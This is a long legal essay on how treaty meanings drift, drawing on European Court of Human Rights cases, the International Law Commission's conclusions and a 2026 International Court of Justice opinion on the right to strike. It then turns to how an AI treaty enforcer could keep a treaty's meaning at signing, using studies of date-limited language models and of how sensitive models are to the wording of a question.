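- Fourteen states recognized conscientious objection between 1916 (the United Kingdom) and 1978 (Spain).
- Nineteen more did so between 1988 and 1998.
- When Armenia convicted and jailed Bayatyan in 2002 and 2003, only four other member states gave people no way to claim the status, and three of those four already had the right in their constitutions.
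- By 2011 only Azerbaijan and Turkey had not passed laws that fully implemented it.

The court called this a "virtually general consensus". It also cited developments outside national law. The United Nations Human Rights Committee had accepted in 1993 that the right could follow from a similar article in another treaty, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000) expressly mentions the right. When Armenia joined the Council of Europe, it had itself promised to introduce civilian service.

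The judges then used the count again to set Armenia's "margin of appreciation", the leeway a state normally has to decide whether a restriction on a right is necessary. The margin was narrow because nearly every other state had managed to offer objectors an alternative. Armenia therefore needed compelling reasons for jailing Bayatyan, and the court found none.

The court based its ruling on more than changed conditions. Its first step, as the blog Strasbourg Observers (2011) pointed out, was to correct the commission's mistake about Article 4. The judges concluded from the drafting records that the clause on objectors only clarifies what counts as forced labor, and neither grants nor excludes a right. If so, Article 9 could have protected objectors from the start. But the judges also said the commission's reading reflected the ideas of its time. They did not say whether the old mistake or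 the new consensus alone would have justified the ruling.

### The same words, sixteen years apart

The consensus in Bayatyan's case was so broad that it would have met almost any threshold. The evidence of consensus was more mixed in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002). Goodwin was a trans woman who had undergone surgery at a National Health Service hospital in 1990. British law still treated her as a man, so she had to pay national insurance contributions until 65 instead of 60, and she could not marry a man. She relied on the rights to respect for private life (Article 8) and to marry (Article 12).

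The court had already ruled against trans applicants from the United Kingdom in *Rees v. The United Kingdom* (1986), *Cossey v The United Kingdom* (1990), *X, Y and Z v. The United Kingdom* (1997) and *Sheffield and Horsham v The United Kingdom* (1998). The convention's wording on private life did not change in those years.

| Judgment | Evidence about other states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rees*, 1986 | Little common ground, with the law in transition | No violation |
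| *Cossey*, 1990 | As much diversity as in 1986 | No violation |
| *X, Y and Z*, 1997 | No common standard on parental rights for trans people | No violation |
| *Sheffield and Horsham*, 1998 | 33 of 37 countries allowed some change to birth certificates, but states had no common approach to the consequences | No violation |
| *Goodwin*, 2002 | No statistical increase in Europe since 1998, more recognition elsewhere, and still no common approach to the consequences | Violation of Articles 8 and 12 |

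Agence Europe (2002) reported that the final ruling was unanimous.

The figures for 1998 and 2002 come from surveys that Liberty, a British civil liberties organization, submitted in the two cases. The European count hardly changed in those four years, but Liberty found recognition in Singapore, Canada, South Africa, Israel, Australia, New Zealand and most of the United States, none of which is a party to the convention.

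The judges had changed the question they asked about the evidence. In 1998 they had stressed that European states disagreed about what should follow from recognizing a change of sex, for example in marriage, parenthood and data protection. In 2002 the states still disagreed, but the court now found this "hardly surprising" among 43 countries with different legal traditions, and left each of them to work out the details. It gave more weight to the "continuing international trend" toward recognition itself. Anyone who surveys national laws has to choose how detailed a question to ask, and this choice can determine the result in advance.

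The court also had reasons other than the survey. The judges thought it illogical for a state to pay for surgery and then refuse to recognize the result. The United Kingdom already issued updated birth certificates after adoptions, and its government had recently proposed letting people amend their civil records. The court expected no great harm from a further exception for the 2,000 to 5,000 people concerned.

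The court had warned the United Kingdom well in advance, calling in 1986 for the law to be kept under review in light of scientific and social developments. Dissenting judges in the 1990 case (opinion on the legal database Lexploria) took this as a hint that the 1986 ruling might not be final. Still, if a lawyer had advised a trans client in 1998 based on the case law, the advice would have been correct then but wrong four years later.

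### The right to divorce

The court set a limit on the doctrine in *Johnston and Others v. Ireland* (1986). Roy Johnston had separated from his wife and lived for about fifteen years with Janice Williams-Johnston. They could not marry because the Irish constitution prohibited divorce. In June 1986, while their case was before the court, a majority of Irish voters rejected an amendment that would have allowed it. The couple argued that marriages now broke down much more often than when the states drafted the convention, and that the court should read the right to marry in Article 12 in light of that change.

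The judges began with the ordinary meaning of "right to marry", which covers forming a marriage but not ending one. They then turned to the drafting records. The drafters had based Article 12 on an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that also promises equal rights during marriage and "at its dissolution", but they left that part out. Their rapporteur explained that they meant to guarantee only the right to marry. When the states drew up a protocol on the rights of spouses in 1984, they again did not include a right to divorce.

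The court concluded that it could not use evolutive interpretation to derive a right "that was not included therein at the outset", particularly when the omission was deliberate. It also refused to find a right to divorce in Article 8, although it conceded that a vague notion like "respect" for family life is more open to an evolving reading. In *Babiarz v Poland* (2017), the court repeated that neither article gives a right to divorce.

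The couple's daughter won her Article 8 claim in the same judgment. Irish law gave her fewer rights than a child of married parents, including weaker rights to inherit from her father. The court relied on efforts in many member states to reduce such differences, and on a reform bill before the Irish parliament. It therefore judged the daughter's treatment by current standards, while deciding the divorce question by the drafters' original intentions.

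This limit is hard to reconcile with Bayatyan's case. The drafters of the convention knew about conscientious objectors and wrote a clause about them that guarantees them nothing. One can distinguish the cases, because the drafters removed divorce from the text they were copying, whereas they left conscientious objection open. But that is a small difference for deciding whether the court can recognise a right, and it depends on how well the drafting records have survived.

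### Legislating without consent

Armenia argued that the convention let each state decide whether to recognize objectors, so a state could not be in breach just because most others had chosen to recognize them. Alvina Gyulumyan, the only dissenter in the Grand Chamber, agreed. She thought the court should protect the rights in the convention and not create new ones. She also pointed out that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had twice recommended adding the right by protocol, in 2001 and 2006, and that the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, had not accepted the proposal.

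This is the best evidence for the objection. When governments decline to amend a treaty and judges reach the same result by interpretation, it is hard to say that the governments agreed to it. In 1986 the Court counted the absence of a protocol on divorce against the applicants, but in 2011 the majority gave no weight to the absence of one on conscientious objection. But the Committee of Ministers endorsed the new reading of Article 9 in a 2010 recommendation, so governments had accepted the meaning by then, seven years after Bayatyan left prison.

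The usual reply to the objection is that states consented to the method when they accepted vague ("open-textured") words and a court to apply them. Fitzmaurice conceded much of this in his dissent. He wrote that the court has to supply a meaning because Article 3 defines none of its terms, and he called this "perfectly acceptable" and even inevitable. He also understood that the drafters had avoided definitions because these would have shown governments how to evade the article. He objected only when the court implied that the meaning it had supplied was already in the article.

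States also chose to accept the court's jurisdiction, which was optional in the 1970s. The United Kingdom accepted it for the Isle of Man by a declaration that had to be renewed. The last declaration had expired before the Tyrer case reached the court, but the government still agreed to let the judges decide it. Armenia joined the convention in 2002, twenty-four years after the court announced the living instrument doctrine. Armenia told the court that it agreed with the doctrine, and argued only that judges should apply the interpretation that prevailed when Armenia convicted Bayatyan.

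This reply is more convincing for Armenia than for the states that signed in 1950. It is also a better justification for giving content to "degrading" than for adding a right to refuse military service. It shows that somebody must supply the meaning, but not that the meaning should come from other countries' laws. The best argument for the survey may be that having to check first what states do leaves judges less free to impose their own opinions when they must supply a meaning.

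A commentary on Bayatyan's case from ICLRS, a center for the study of law and religion, proposes a compromise. The court may derive a new obligation if it has a firm basis in an existing right, if the state concerned consents, and if that consent is part of a wider consensus. Armenia's promise to introduce civilian service arguably counts as consent. But the compromise would have blocked two of the court's best-known rulings, because the Isle of Man had voted to keep the birch and the British government opposed Goodwin's claim.

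The judges move further ahead of national law in some cases than in others. In 2011 they mostly followed it, since only two member states had yet to implement the right. In 2002 they went further and found a violation of the right to marry, although by Liberty's figures only 54% of the states allowed trans people to marry someone of the sex opposite to their acquired gender. Another 14% did not, and the position in the remaining 32% was unclear.

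### The survey and the missing threshold

An AI enforcer could carry out a survey like Liberty's. For each party to a treaty, it would find the relevant law or official practice, record the date it began, and classify it by how it answers a fixed question. It would need a category for unclear cases, as Liberty's did. It should also record each state's reason for changing its law, where the state gave one, because Fitzmaurice's objection applies to machines too. A system that reads many languages could repeat the survey every month, whereas the court looks only when somebody brings a case.

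The court has never said how many states are enough. No percentage would reproduce its decisions, since 33 of 37 countries were not enough in 1998 and almost the same count helped Goodwin win in 2002. It has also not said how much a trend counts compared with the current total, or how much states outside the treaty count. An engineer would have to choose these values, and the parties could reasonably ask who had authorized the choice.

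The judgments also don't identify the day on which a meaning changes. In an opinion in a later case against Armenia, also on Lexploria, Judge Ziemele understood the court to mean that a state must respect objectors once international law establishes the right and the state has ratified the convention. But the survey shows recognition spreading over almost ninety years, with no obvious point at which the right was established. By the end of 1994, 25 of the states on the court's list had recognized objectors, some of them before joining the Council of Europe, yet the commission still ruled against an objector the following year. A court can leave the date vague and decide only that the change had happened by 2002, but an enforcer that checks conduct every day must determine which meaning applies each day.

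In the imagined treaty on AI research, fourteen of the twenty states (70%) have replaced prior approval of experiments with a morning summary. The European case law does not establish whether 70% is enough. In all the cases here where the court relied on changing standards, it gave individuals more protection against their governments, and it justified keeping the convention up to date because the convention exists to protect human rights. That justification does not support using consensus as the fourteen states do, to relax a duty they owe to the other six.

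## When does later state practice prove that the parties agree on a new meaning?

Under Article 31(3)(b) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, later practice is authentic evidence of a treaty's meaning only if it establishes that the parties agree. The European Court of Human Rights has been less strict, finding that a right had changed even though some governments had not accepted the change. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice applied the Article 31(3)(b) test to a labor treaty and found no such agreement, but it still adopted the reading that most of the parties favored.

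### Whose conduct counts, and when silence does

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who draft and clarify rules for the United Nations, provides the most detailed guidance on the test. In 2018 it completed thirteen conclusions on how later agreements and practice bear on a treaty's meaning. The UN General Assembly annexed them to its resolution *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), which brings them to states' attention without making them binding.

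Practice can be any conduct by which a state applies the treaty, through its government, parliament, courts or other public bodies. The conduct of companies and other private groups is not practice, although it can help an interpreter assess what states are doing. In the imagined treaty on AI research, the researchers who read a morning summary instead of approving each experiment may well work for companies. If so, their habits prove nothing by themselves, even if they are common in fourteen countries. But if a national regulator inspects a laboratory, sees that its staff rely on summaries, and renews its license because it considers this "meaningful human supervision", the state has applied the treaty.

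The regulator's reason matters because Conclusion 6 requires the parties to have taken a position on what the treaty means. Merely agreeing to suspend a rule temporarily or to adopt a practical arrangement is not enough. For example, a regulator might accept summaries only because there are too few qualified researchers to approve every experiment. Requiring a position on meaning answers, at least in principle, Fitzmaurice's objection that a survey of national laws leaves out states' reasons.

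Under Conclusion 10, the parties must share an understanding that they are aware of and accept, so parallel conduct alone is not enough. The understanding need not be legally binding. The parties don't all have to act on it, and a state's silence may count as acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". Skotnikov's reasoning about the San Juan River fits this standard well, since Nicaragua knew about the tourist boats and had protested only about police boats. The six states that still approve every experiment may not know what happens in laboratories elsewhere, so their silence would be weak evidence of acceptance until the other fourteen told them about the summaries.

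A state's silence is weaker evidence of agreement when the reading comes from a committee of experts set up under the treaty. Under Conclusion 13, nobody may presume that a state accepts such a committee's reading just because it has not objected.

The weight of practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it. Even unanimous practice does not automatically settle the meaning. The International Law Commission (2022) explained in its commentary that "authentic" evidence has special authority because it reflects the parties' common will, but that an interpreter still weighs it together with the text, context and purpose. The parties can also make an interpretation binding. For example, the North American Free Trade Agreement let an intergovernmental commission issue interpretations that bound arbitrators.

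Practice that falls short of agreement remains a supplementary means under Article 32, even if only one party follows it.

### Where interpretation stops

Under Conclusion 7, agreed practice may narrow or widen the range of possible interpretations, or settle on one of them. Parties who agree on a practice are also presumed to intend to interpret their treaty, not to amend or modify it. The commission added that the possibility of modifying a treaty through practice "has not been generally recognized". In 1966 it proposed an article that would have allowed such modification, but states deleted it at the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention.

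If the parties' practice fits a possible reading of the treaty, their agreement is therefore a strong reason to choose that reading. Otherwise, they need an amendment or some other new agreement. Suppose that all twenty regulators ignored training runs of up to 10^27 operations. "10^26" cannot be read as 10^27, so an AI enforcer should treat the runs as unpunished breaches, not as evidence that the limit has risen. Morning summaries are a harder case, because "supervision" can describe both approving an experiment in advance and checking it afterwards.

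The presumption protects states from losing their treaty rights through lax enforcement, but it encourages interpreters to describe large changes as interpretations. For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for the Security Council's substantive decisions. The council has long let such decisions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. Few people reading the English text alone would say a state concurs by abstaining. The court's 2009 judgment on the San Juan River is also hard to reconcile with the commission's caution, since the judges said that later practice can show a tacit agreement to depart from the original intention.

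### Does the original intention come first?

Under Conclusion 8, later agreements and practice may help an interpreter determine whether the parties' "presumed intention" when they made the treaty was to use a term whose meaning could evolve. This treats later conduct as evidence of an earlier intention. That is reasonable if, for example, two states begin applying a word to new inventions soon after signing and neither treats this as unusual. It is less convincing when the conduct comes 140 years later, from officials with no personal knowledge of the negotiations.

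The wording bears on a dispute over whether the original intention should have priority. Conclusion 8 seems to give it priority, because later practice serves there only to show what the parties intended at the start. The commentary on Conclusion 3 supports the opposite view, since it recognizes that the parties' common will has authority over the meaning "even after the conclusion of the treaty". In the International Law Commission's debate on the final draft, one member, Cissé, welcomed later practice as an expression of the "dynamic nature" of international law. The text that the commission adopted is more cautious. It does not choose between frozen and evolutive interpretation in general, and it treats "presumed intention" as the result of applying Articles 31 and 32, not as a separate historical fact to be found in the archives. This is close to Bjorge's definition of intention and is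 circular in the same way.

The dispute matters mainly when the parties disagree today, because if they all agree, their agreement counts whatever they intended at signing. An interpreter who wants to apply a new meaning over a party's objection needs a basis other than agreement. The obvious one is an original intention that the term should evolve, but the International Court of Justice found a different basis in 2026.

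### A treaty that never mentions strikes

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all have a vote. Its Convention No. 87 (1948) protects freedom of association, meaning the right of workers and employers to form organizations. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* reports 157 ratifications. Article 3 gives these organizations the right to organize their "activities" and formulate their programs, but the convention does not contain the word "strike".

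Over forty years, the ILO's supervisory bodies came to read a right to strike into Convention No. 87. In 1952 its Committee on Freedom of Association called the right an essential part of trade union rights, but didn't link it to the convention. In 1959 the Committee of Experts, which reviews governments' reports, saw only "a possibility" that a ban on strikes might breach the convention. By 1973 it viewed a general ban as a considerable restriction on what unions could do for their members, and in 1992 it stated that the right to organize activities includes organizing strikes.

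Employers' representatives began to contest this reading in 1989. In 2012 they refused to discuss any cases involving the right to strike, and the committee that examines individual countries heard no cases that year. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice whether the convention protects the right. The vote was 33 to 21, according to CEBRI's *O direito de greve*.

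Neither side's argument depended on the convention's meaning having changed. The International Trade Union Confederation argued that the convention had always protected the right to strike, according to OnLabor's *From the Shop Floor to World Court*. Japan told the court, in a statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that the absence of the word "strike" was a sign that the convention did not cover strikes.

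In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), issued on 21 May, the International Court of Justice advised by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges did not define the right's content or limits.

The judges started with the text. An "activity" is any action that people take to pursue an objective, and a strike is one of the main actions that unions take to defend their members. The convention allows national law to limit its guarantees for the police and armed forces, but does not exclude strikes. Its purpose is to protect freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions. The judges concluded that the ordinary meaning, read with this context and purpose, "indicates" that the convention protects the right to strike.

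### Most parties, but not all

The court then looked for agreement in later practice. The supervisory bodies' statements could not establish agreement by themselves because the bodies are not parties to the treaty, so the court examined how states had responded. It found that a "significant majority" of the parties had accepted the bodies' reading, but that a number had challenged it from time to time. Some also objected or expressed reservations during the proceedings.

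That was enough to defeat the argument from Article 31(3)(b), because the court held that nobody can infer agreement from the parties' practice when they express conflicting positions. It did not ask how large the majority was or whether the objectors had good reasons. It also drew no conclusion from the national laws and court decisions that the participants had submitted. A survey like the one in Bayatyan's case would have failed this test as long as a state such as Turkey openly rejected the right.

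The court had taken the same view in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention allows a state to license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia sued Japan over its Antarctic program and relied partly on resolutions in which the International Whaling Commission, where the parties meet, had urged members to prefer research methods that do not kill whales. The court pointed out that many of these resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they were neither a subsequent agreement nor practice that established one. In the resolutions that had passed by consensus, the commission had only asked states to consider whether other methods would work, which did not amount to a ban on lethal methods.

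Japan lost the case anyway, by twelve votes to four, because the program's design and the number of whales it planned to kill were not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges also held that the parties have a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission and should give due regard to its recommendations to assess other methods. Two judges would have taken a stricter approach. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* treated the convention as a "living instrument", and *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* (2014) argued that lethal methods must be indispensable to the research.

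Japan's opposition prevented the court from finding that the parties agreed in both cases. In 2014 the court did not use the contested resolutions as evidence of what most parties thought. In 2026 it used the majority's views, and it also found a "common understanding" in other treaties.

### The common understanding

Article 31(3)(c) requires an interpreter to take into account relevant rules of international law that apply "in the relations between the parties". No other treaty on the right to strike binds every party to Convention No. 87. The court held that this did not matter, because a rule can apply between the parties if it expresses their common understanding of the treaty. An interpreter can presume such an understanding when states have adopted the rule so widely that all the parties can be taken to have implicitly accepted it.

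The judges found relevant rules in the two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights expressly protects the right to strike, provided that people exercise it in line with national law. The covenant on civil and political rights mentions only freedom of association, but the committee that monitors it has for more than 25 years read that freedom as including strikes. (In 1986 the same committee had decided the opposite, in a complaint from Canada.)

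Membership of the three treaties overlaps heavily:

| | Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | Covenant on civil and political rights |
|---|---|---|
| States that belong to the covenant | 173 | 175 |
| Parties to Convention No. 87 that do not | 8 | 7 |

If 157 states have ratified Convention No. 87, about 95% of them belong to each covenant. Only the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia belong to neither, and the court examined them one by one. The Comoros had told the Committee of Experts that its labor code recognized the right to strike. Cuba had said that none of its laws prohibited strikes. Kiribati had changed its strike law after the committee asked it to. For Saint Lucia, a party to Convention No. 87 since 1980, the court could cite no statement or change of law, only the absence of any recorded objection. It concluded that all four seemed to understand the convention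 as protecting the right to strike.

The court then considered states that had joined the first covenant with reservations to its clause on strikes. Most of these reservations concerned public officials or essential services. Kuwait had rejected the clause entirely, but the court noted that Kuwait had never objected to the supervisory bodies' reading of Convention No. 87. The court counted four states in the proceedings that opposed that reading: Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland. None of them had excluded the right to strike when it joined the covenant.

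The International Court of Justice held on this evidence that the covenants "assist in establishing a common understanding" that freedom of association under Convention No. 87 includes the right to strike.

The court's treatment of Saint Lucia is hard to reconcile with the commission's rule that silence about an expert body's reading does not imply acceptance. The court can avoid a formal contradiction because the rule concerns agreement through practice, whereas the court was looking for a common understanding through other treaties, and because the ILO's committees do not strictly meet the commission's definition of expert treaty bodies. But the reason for the rule seems to apply equally here, since a small state cannot answer every committee report and its silence is weak evidence of what it believes.

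### Evidence to confirm the reading

After reaching its answer under Article 31, the court checked whether supplementary means under Article 32 confirmed it. It found the drafting records inconclusive. The discussions in 1947 and 1948 had mostly concerned public officials, and although the Netherlands had wanted to exclude the right to strike from the convention altogether, very few states had addressed the right in general.

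The court then returned to the majority's practice, this time as a supplementary means of interpretation, and counted the acceptance of a "significant majority" in favor of the right. It cited a 2015 statement by the Governing Body's 28 government members that freedom of association could not be fully realized without protecting a right to strike.

At this stage, the court also returned to the views of the supervisory bodies. In a 2010 case, it had said that it should give "great weight" to the views of the Human Rights Committee, an independent body that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights. It now held that it could give the same weight to the views of the ILO's bodies, although it is never obliged to follow them. Finally, it found that regional treaties in Africa, the Arab world, Europe and the Americas also connect the right to strike with freedom of association.

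The opinion never mentions evolving meaning. The judges come closest when they remark that the supervisory bodies "progressively recognized" the right. They did not use the presumption from the San Juan case, even though "activities" names a class and the convention has no end date. They did not need it, because workers were already striking in 1948 and the word could have covered strikes from the beginning. Guillaume reasoned similarly about paying passengers on the San Juan.

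However, the way people applied the convention did change. For a time, the Committee on Freedom of Association considered that the convention did not address strikes, but by 1977 it was linking the right to strike to Article 3. This was meaning drift, however the law classifies it. An AI enforcer that had followed the committees' views from the start would have ignored strike bans in the 1950s and acted against them in the 1990s. If the convention protected the right all along, the enforcer's earlier decisions were wrong, but if the meaning evolved, both sets of decisions could have been right when it made them. The court did not have to choose between these accounts because the ILO had asked only what the convention protects now.

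### Can a majority now bind the objectors?

The four dissenters were Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud. Tomka thought the convention protects organizations' formation, autonomy and internal administration, but not particular forms of economic action such as strikes. Xue called the ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation" (UN News, 2026).

Several of the judges' objections concern consent. In Völkerrechtsblog's *(Un)Common Understandings* (2026), Nippert and Geiersbach explain that Tomka reads "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) as all the parties, so a rule from another treaty is relevant only if it binds every one of them. He complained that the majority had repeatedly treated inaction as consent. Hmoud warned against binding states indirectly against their will. Abraham found the court's reasoning circular because it relied on committees' interpretations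 before establishing their legal weight.

The opinion's wording partly supports these critics. The court describes practice under Article 31(3)(b) as a way to establish the parties' "common understanding", and it finds that the practice did not establish one because some parties openly disagreed. A few paragraphs later, it uses the covenants to help establish a common understanding among the same parties on the same point, even though the objectors had not changed their position.

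A good reply is that the four objectors had all joined a covenant that expressly protects the right to strike, so the court was holding them to something they had signed, not only to what other states believed. But a state can accept a right in one treaty without thinking that another treaty contains it. The covenant lists the right to strike separately from the right to form and join trade unions, which could suggest that its drafters did not think one included the other. Joining the covenant also does not mean accepting supervision of strike law by the ILO's committees.

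The majority can also argue that the text had already decided the matter. If the word "activities" includes strikes, the objectors are bound by what they ratified, and the later evidence only confirms that meaning. Vice-President Sebutinde took this position most firmly. She found the text clear enough to make supplementary means of interpretation unnecessary, as Emtseva reports in Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026). The full court held only that strikes are "capable of falling within" the ordinary meaning of "activities", not that they do. A weaker argument from the text makes the result depend more on later evidence, so the objectors' lack of consent matters more.

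Judges who agreed with the result also had doubts about the method. Georg Nolte, who had led the commission's work on the 2018 conclusions before he joined the court, accepted that consent can be informal but questioned whether silence alone can show a common understanding. He would have used the covenants only as supplementary means of interpretation. Bhandari would have given the ILO's committees "due weight" instead of "great weight", because they lack the judicial character of human rights committees.

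Nippert and Geiersbach defend the court on Saint Lucia. They argue that ignoring Saint Lucia's decades of silence would treat it as a passive bystander rather than a state fully able to speak for itself. But they fault the court for offering no theory of when silence amounts to acceptance. Emtseva worries instead that courts could now settle on a reading from the text and then set aside inconvenient drafting records as inconclusive.

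Under the opinion, a majority cannot bind objectors simply by outnumbering them. Article 31(3)(b) still requires agreement, the court used majority practice only to confirm a reading it had reached by other means, and an advisory opinion does not bind states. But objecting now protects a state less than the result under Article 31(3)(b) suggests, because the state's commitments under other treaties and the practice it objected to can both count against it.

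The fourteen states in the imagined AI treaty could use both routes. If one of the other six formally protests against morning summaries, the fourteen can no longer claim that practice has established agreement. But if the protesting state has joined a later treaty that accepts checking experiments afterwards as human supervision, they can argue from the 2026 opinion that it shares a common understanding with them. The argument is much weaker if the state has stayed out of that treaty, because the court treated the position of states outside the covenants as significant, and none of the four it examined had openly objected.

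The practice of the fourteen might have more influence under Article 32. The court used majority practice only to confirm a meaning, because it did not consider Convention No. 87 ambiguous. "Meaningful human supervision" may well remain ambiguous after interpretation under Article 31, and supplementary means such as majority practice could then determine its meaning. The vaguer the term, therefore, the more a majority's practice can influence the result. But the six states' practice is admissible on the same basis, and neither the commission nor the court has said how to weigh the practice of fourteen regulators against that of six.

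## Can an AI enforcer be made to keep the meaning a treaty had at signing?

An enforcer built to keep the frozen meaning would look for the answer that all twenty states would have given on the day they signed, so it would not have to weigh fourteen regulators against six. Its engineers would need to keep three things unchanged: the treaty's text and definitions, the evidence of what the words meant at signing, and the AI model with its instructions. The text is easy to keep unchanged and the evidence fairly easy, but the model and its instructions are the hardest. Even a model that read the treaty perfectly could not make up for a number in it that had gone out of date.

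### The text and its definitions

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a stable, certified reference text for every state's agents. It adds that negotiators could write much more detailed treaties than they do now, because AI agents can search very long documents quickly. They could give each section its own rules of interpretation and include conditional rules for technologies that do not exist yet.

Definitions reduce drift in meaning but cannot eliminate it. Suppose the twenty states define "meaningful human supervision" as a researcher's approval of each experiment before it starts. That settles the case of the morning summaries, but six years later an AI system might bundle a thousand runs under one heading and ask a researcher to approve the bundle with a single click. Whether the researcher has approved one experiment or a thousand depends on the meaning of "experiment", which the definition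 does not explain. The states could define that word too, but the paper accepts that longer texts may bring new ambiguities and that negotiators often lack the time or political will to agree on details.

Treaties written in several languages add a further complication. The paper leaves open whether equally authentic versions would make agents' readings diverge or keep them stable, since an agent could use one version to clarify another. The treaty in the *Kasikili/Sedudu* case shows the risk of divergence, because its English and German terms came to differ in meaning over time.

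A model may also apply the wrong version of the law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on cases under older and newer versions of statutes. All nine scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. The paper tested the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families separately, and they also did worse on old law.

Ordinary legal tests would probably not reveal this fault. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades a model on which version of a statute it used. It also found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed, so the version often matters in practice. Giving an enforcer the certified treaty text should prevent the crudest errors, but the model will have learned much of what it associates with that text from later commentary. If only some parties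 accept an amendment, each state's agents must also track which version binds their government.

### The evidence of meaning

On the day of signing, the parties could close an archive to additions and tell the enforcer to use nothing else as evidence of meaning. The archive might contain the negotiating records, dictionaries of the time, and descriptions of how laboratories in each state supervised experiments. With an archive like this, the judges in the San Juan case would have had to guess much less about the 1850s.

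An archive would not have fully settled the dispute, because dictionaries of the period gave both sides some support. Archives preserve disagreements as well as agreements, and they contain nothing about questions nobody considered. States that expect an archive to bind them also have a reason to fill it with statements that favor them.

A completely closed archive would also conflict with the Vienna Convention, which requires later agreements to be taken into account (Article 31(3)) and treats negotiating records as only secondary (Article 32). The treaty would have to override both rules expressly. Otherwise the enforcer might keep a meaning that the law no longer supports.

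An archive assembled for a nineteenth-century treaty could include later text by mistake, because the recorded dates of documents can be misleading. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe filtering a huge collection of digitized books to train a model only on text from 1700 to 1913. The model could still state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The researchers traced this to a serial on American mineral resources. The filter had dated every volume to 1882, the year the serial began, so later volumes got through. An early version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

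### Models trained only on old text

A language model learns what words mean from its training text, which for most models is nearly all recent. Such a model may therefore read an old word in a later sense, even when it is given only old documents. A modern model that explains what *comercio* meant in 1858 has probably trained on accounts of the 2009 judgment, so its answer is hardly independent evidence.

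Several groups have tried to avoid this by training models only on text from before a set date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, announced a model trained on text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training, compared with 7.24 billion for the 1913 model. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models of Polish from before 1918.

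These models are weak by current standards. On an easy set of school science questions, Luo and colleagues' own model scored 43.3% and talkie 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. Asked about historical events from before its cutoff, talkie gave the right year and some correct further detail for 34.5% of them, and the best version of the 1913 model did so for 6.2%. No model passed the same test on more than 0.1% of events after its cutoff, so the cutoffs mostly work. Still, a model that cannot recall most major events of its own era is unlikely to work through Articles 31 and 32 unaided.

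Part of the gap comes from testing old models in modern English. Rewriting a common-sense test with old-fashioned prose and settings raised the 1913 model's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered the modern Qwen3-4B's from 66.2% to 54.0%, but the modern model still scored higher.

In a small experiment, the closest to a treaty lawyer's problem, Luo and colleagues asked their model to define nine words whose meanings shifted during the Industrial Revolution. It defined "train" as carriages behind a locomotive but "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and its definition of "matches" left out the kind that people strike. A cutoff date keeps later usage out, but it does not select the usage of any particular year. When applied to a treaty of 1858, a model with a 1913 cutoff would draw on 55 years of later English as well as a century and a half of earlier English. In the experiment, the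 model's definition of "traffic" mentioned "moving goods or persons" and gave "commerce" as a synonym. That seems consistent with Guillaume's view that *comercio* had included passengers all along, but it is one reply about an English word, and the researchers call the exercise preliminary.

Modern models can do surprisingly well on the past. *Chronologic* (2026) first tested which of several answers each model rated as more probable. Talkie led in every category, and some models trained mainly on recent text did worse than chance on some tasks because they favored modern phrasing. When the models had to write out answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 on knowledge of the period and Kimi K3 scored 94.4, against 22.6 for the instruction-tuned version of talkie. Talkie kept a modest lead in how authentic its writing seemed to people. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*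 (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a much smaller model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, which reproduced the period's style better than a present-day model but wrote less coherently.

For an old treaty, the most promising design is probably a capable modern model that reasons from a dated archive. It could consult a date-limited model about how words were used at the time, as a judge consults an old dictionary.

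This is easier for a new treaty. The training data of any model trained before the signing contains no later usage, so the twenty states could store a good model on the day they sign. They would then have to decide what to ask it and keep it working for decades.

### The wording of the question

A model's reading of a text depends on its instructions as well as its parameters. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested how much the phrasing of a question matters. They asked 15 models about 138 scenarios involving disputed words in insurance policies, phrasing the question about each scenario in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the customer was *not* covered, and others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. A consistent model would have reached the same conclusion about a scenario in all nine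 versions.

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. One large Llama model's rate of finding coverage shifted by 46 percentage points when the researchers asked it to agree that the customer was "not covered" instead of "covered". GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios.

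The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same scenarios. GPT-4 came closest to their answers. With the best wording, and a cut-off point chosen using those answers, its probabilities predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". It was far off in the case of an artist whose bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability, but only 17% of the people thought the damage was covered.

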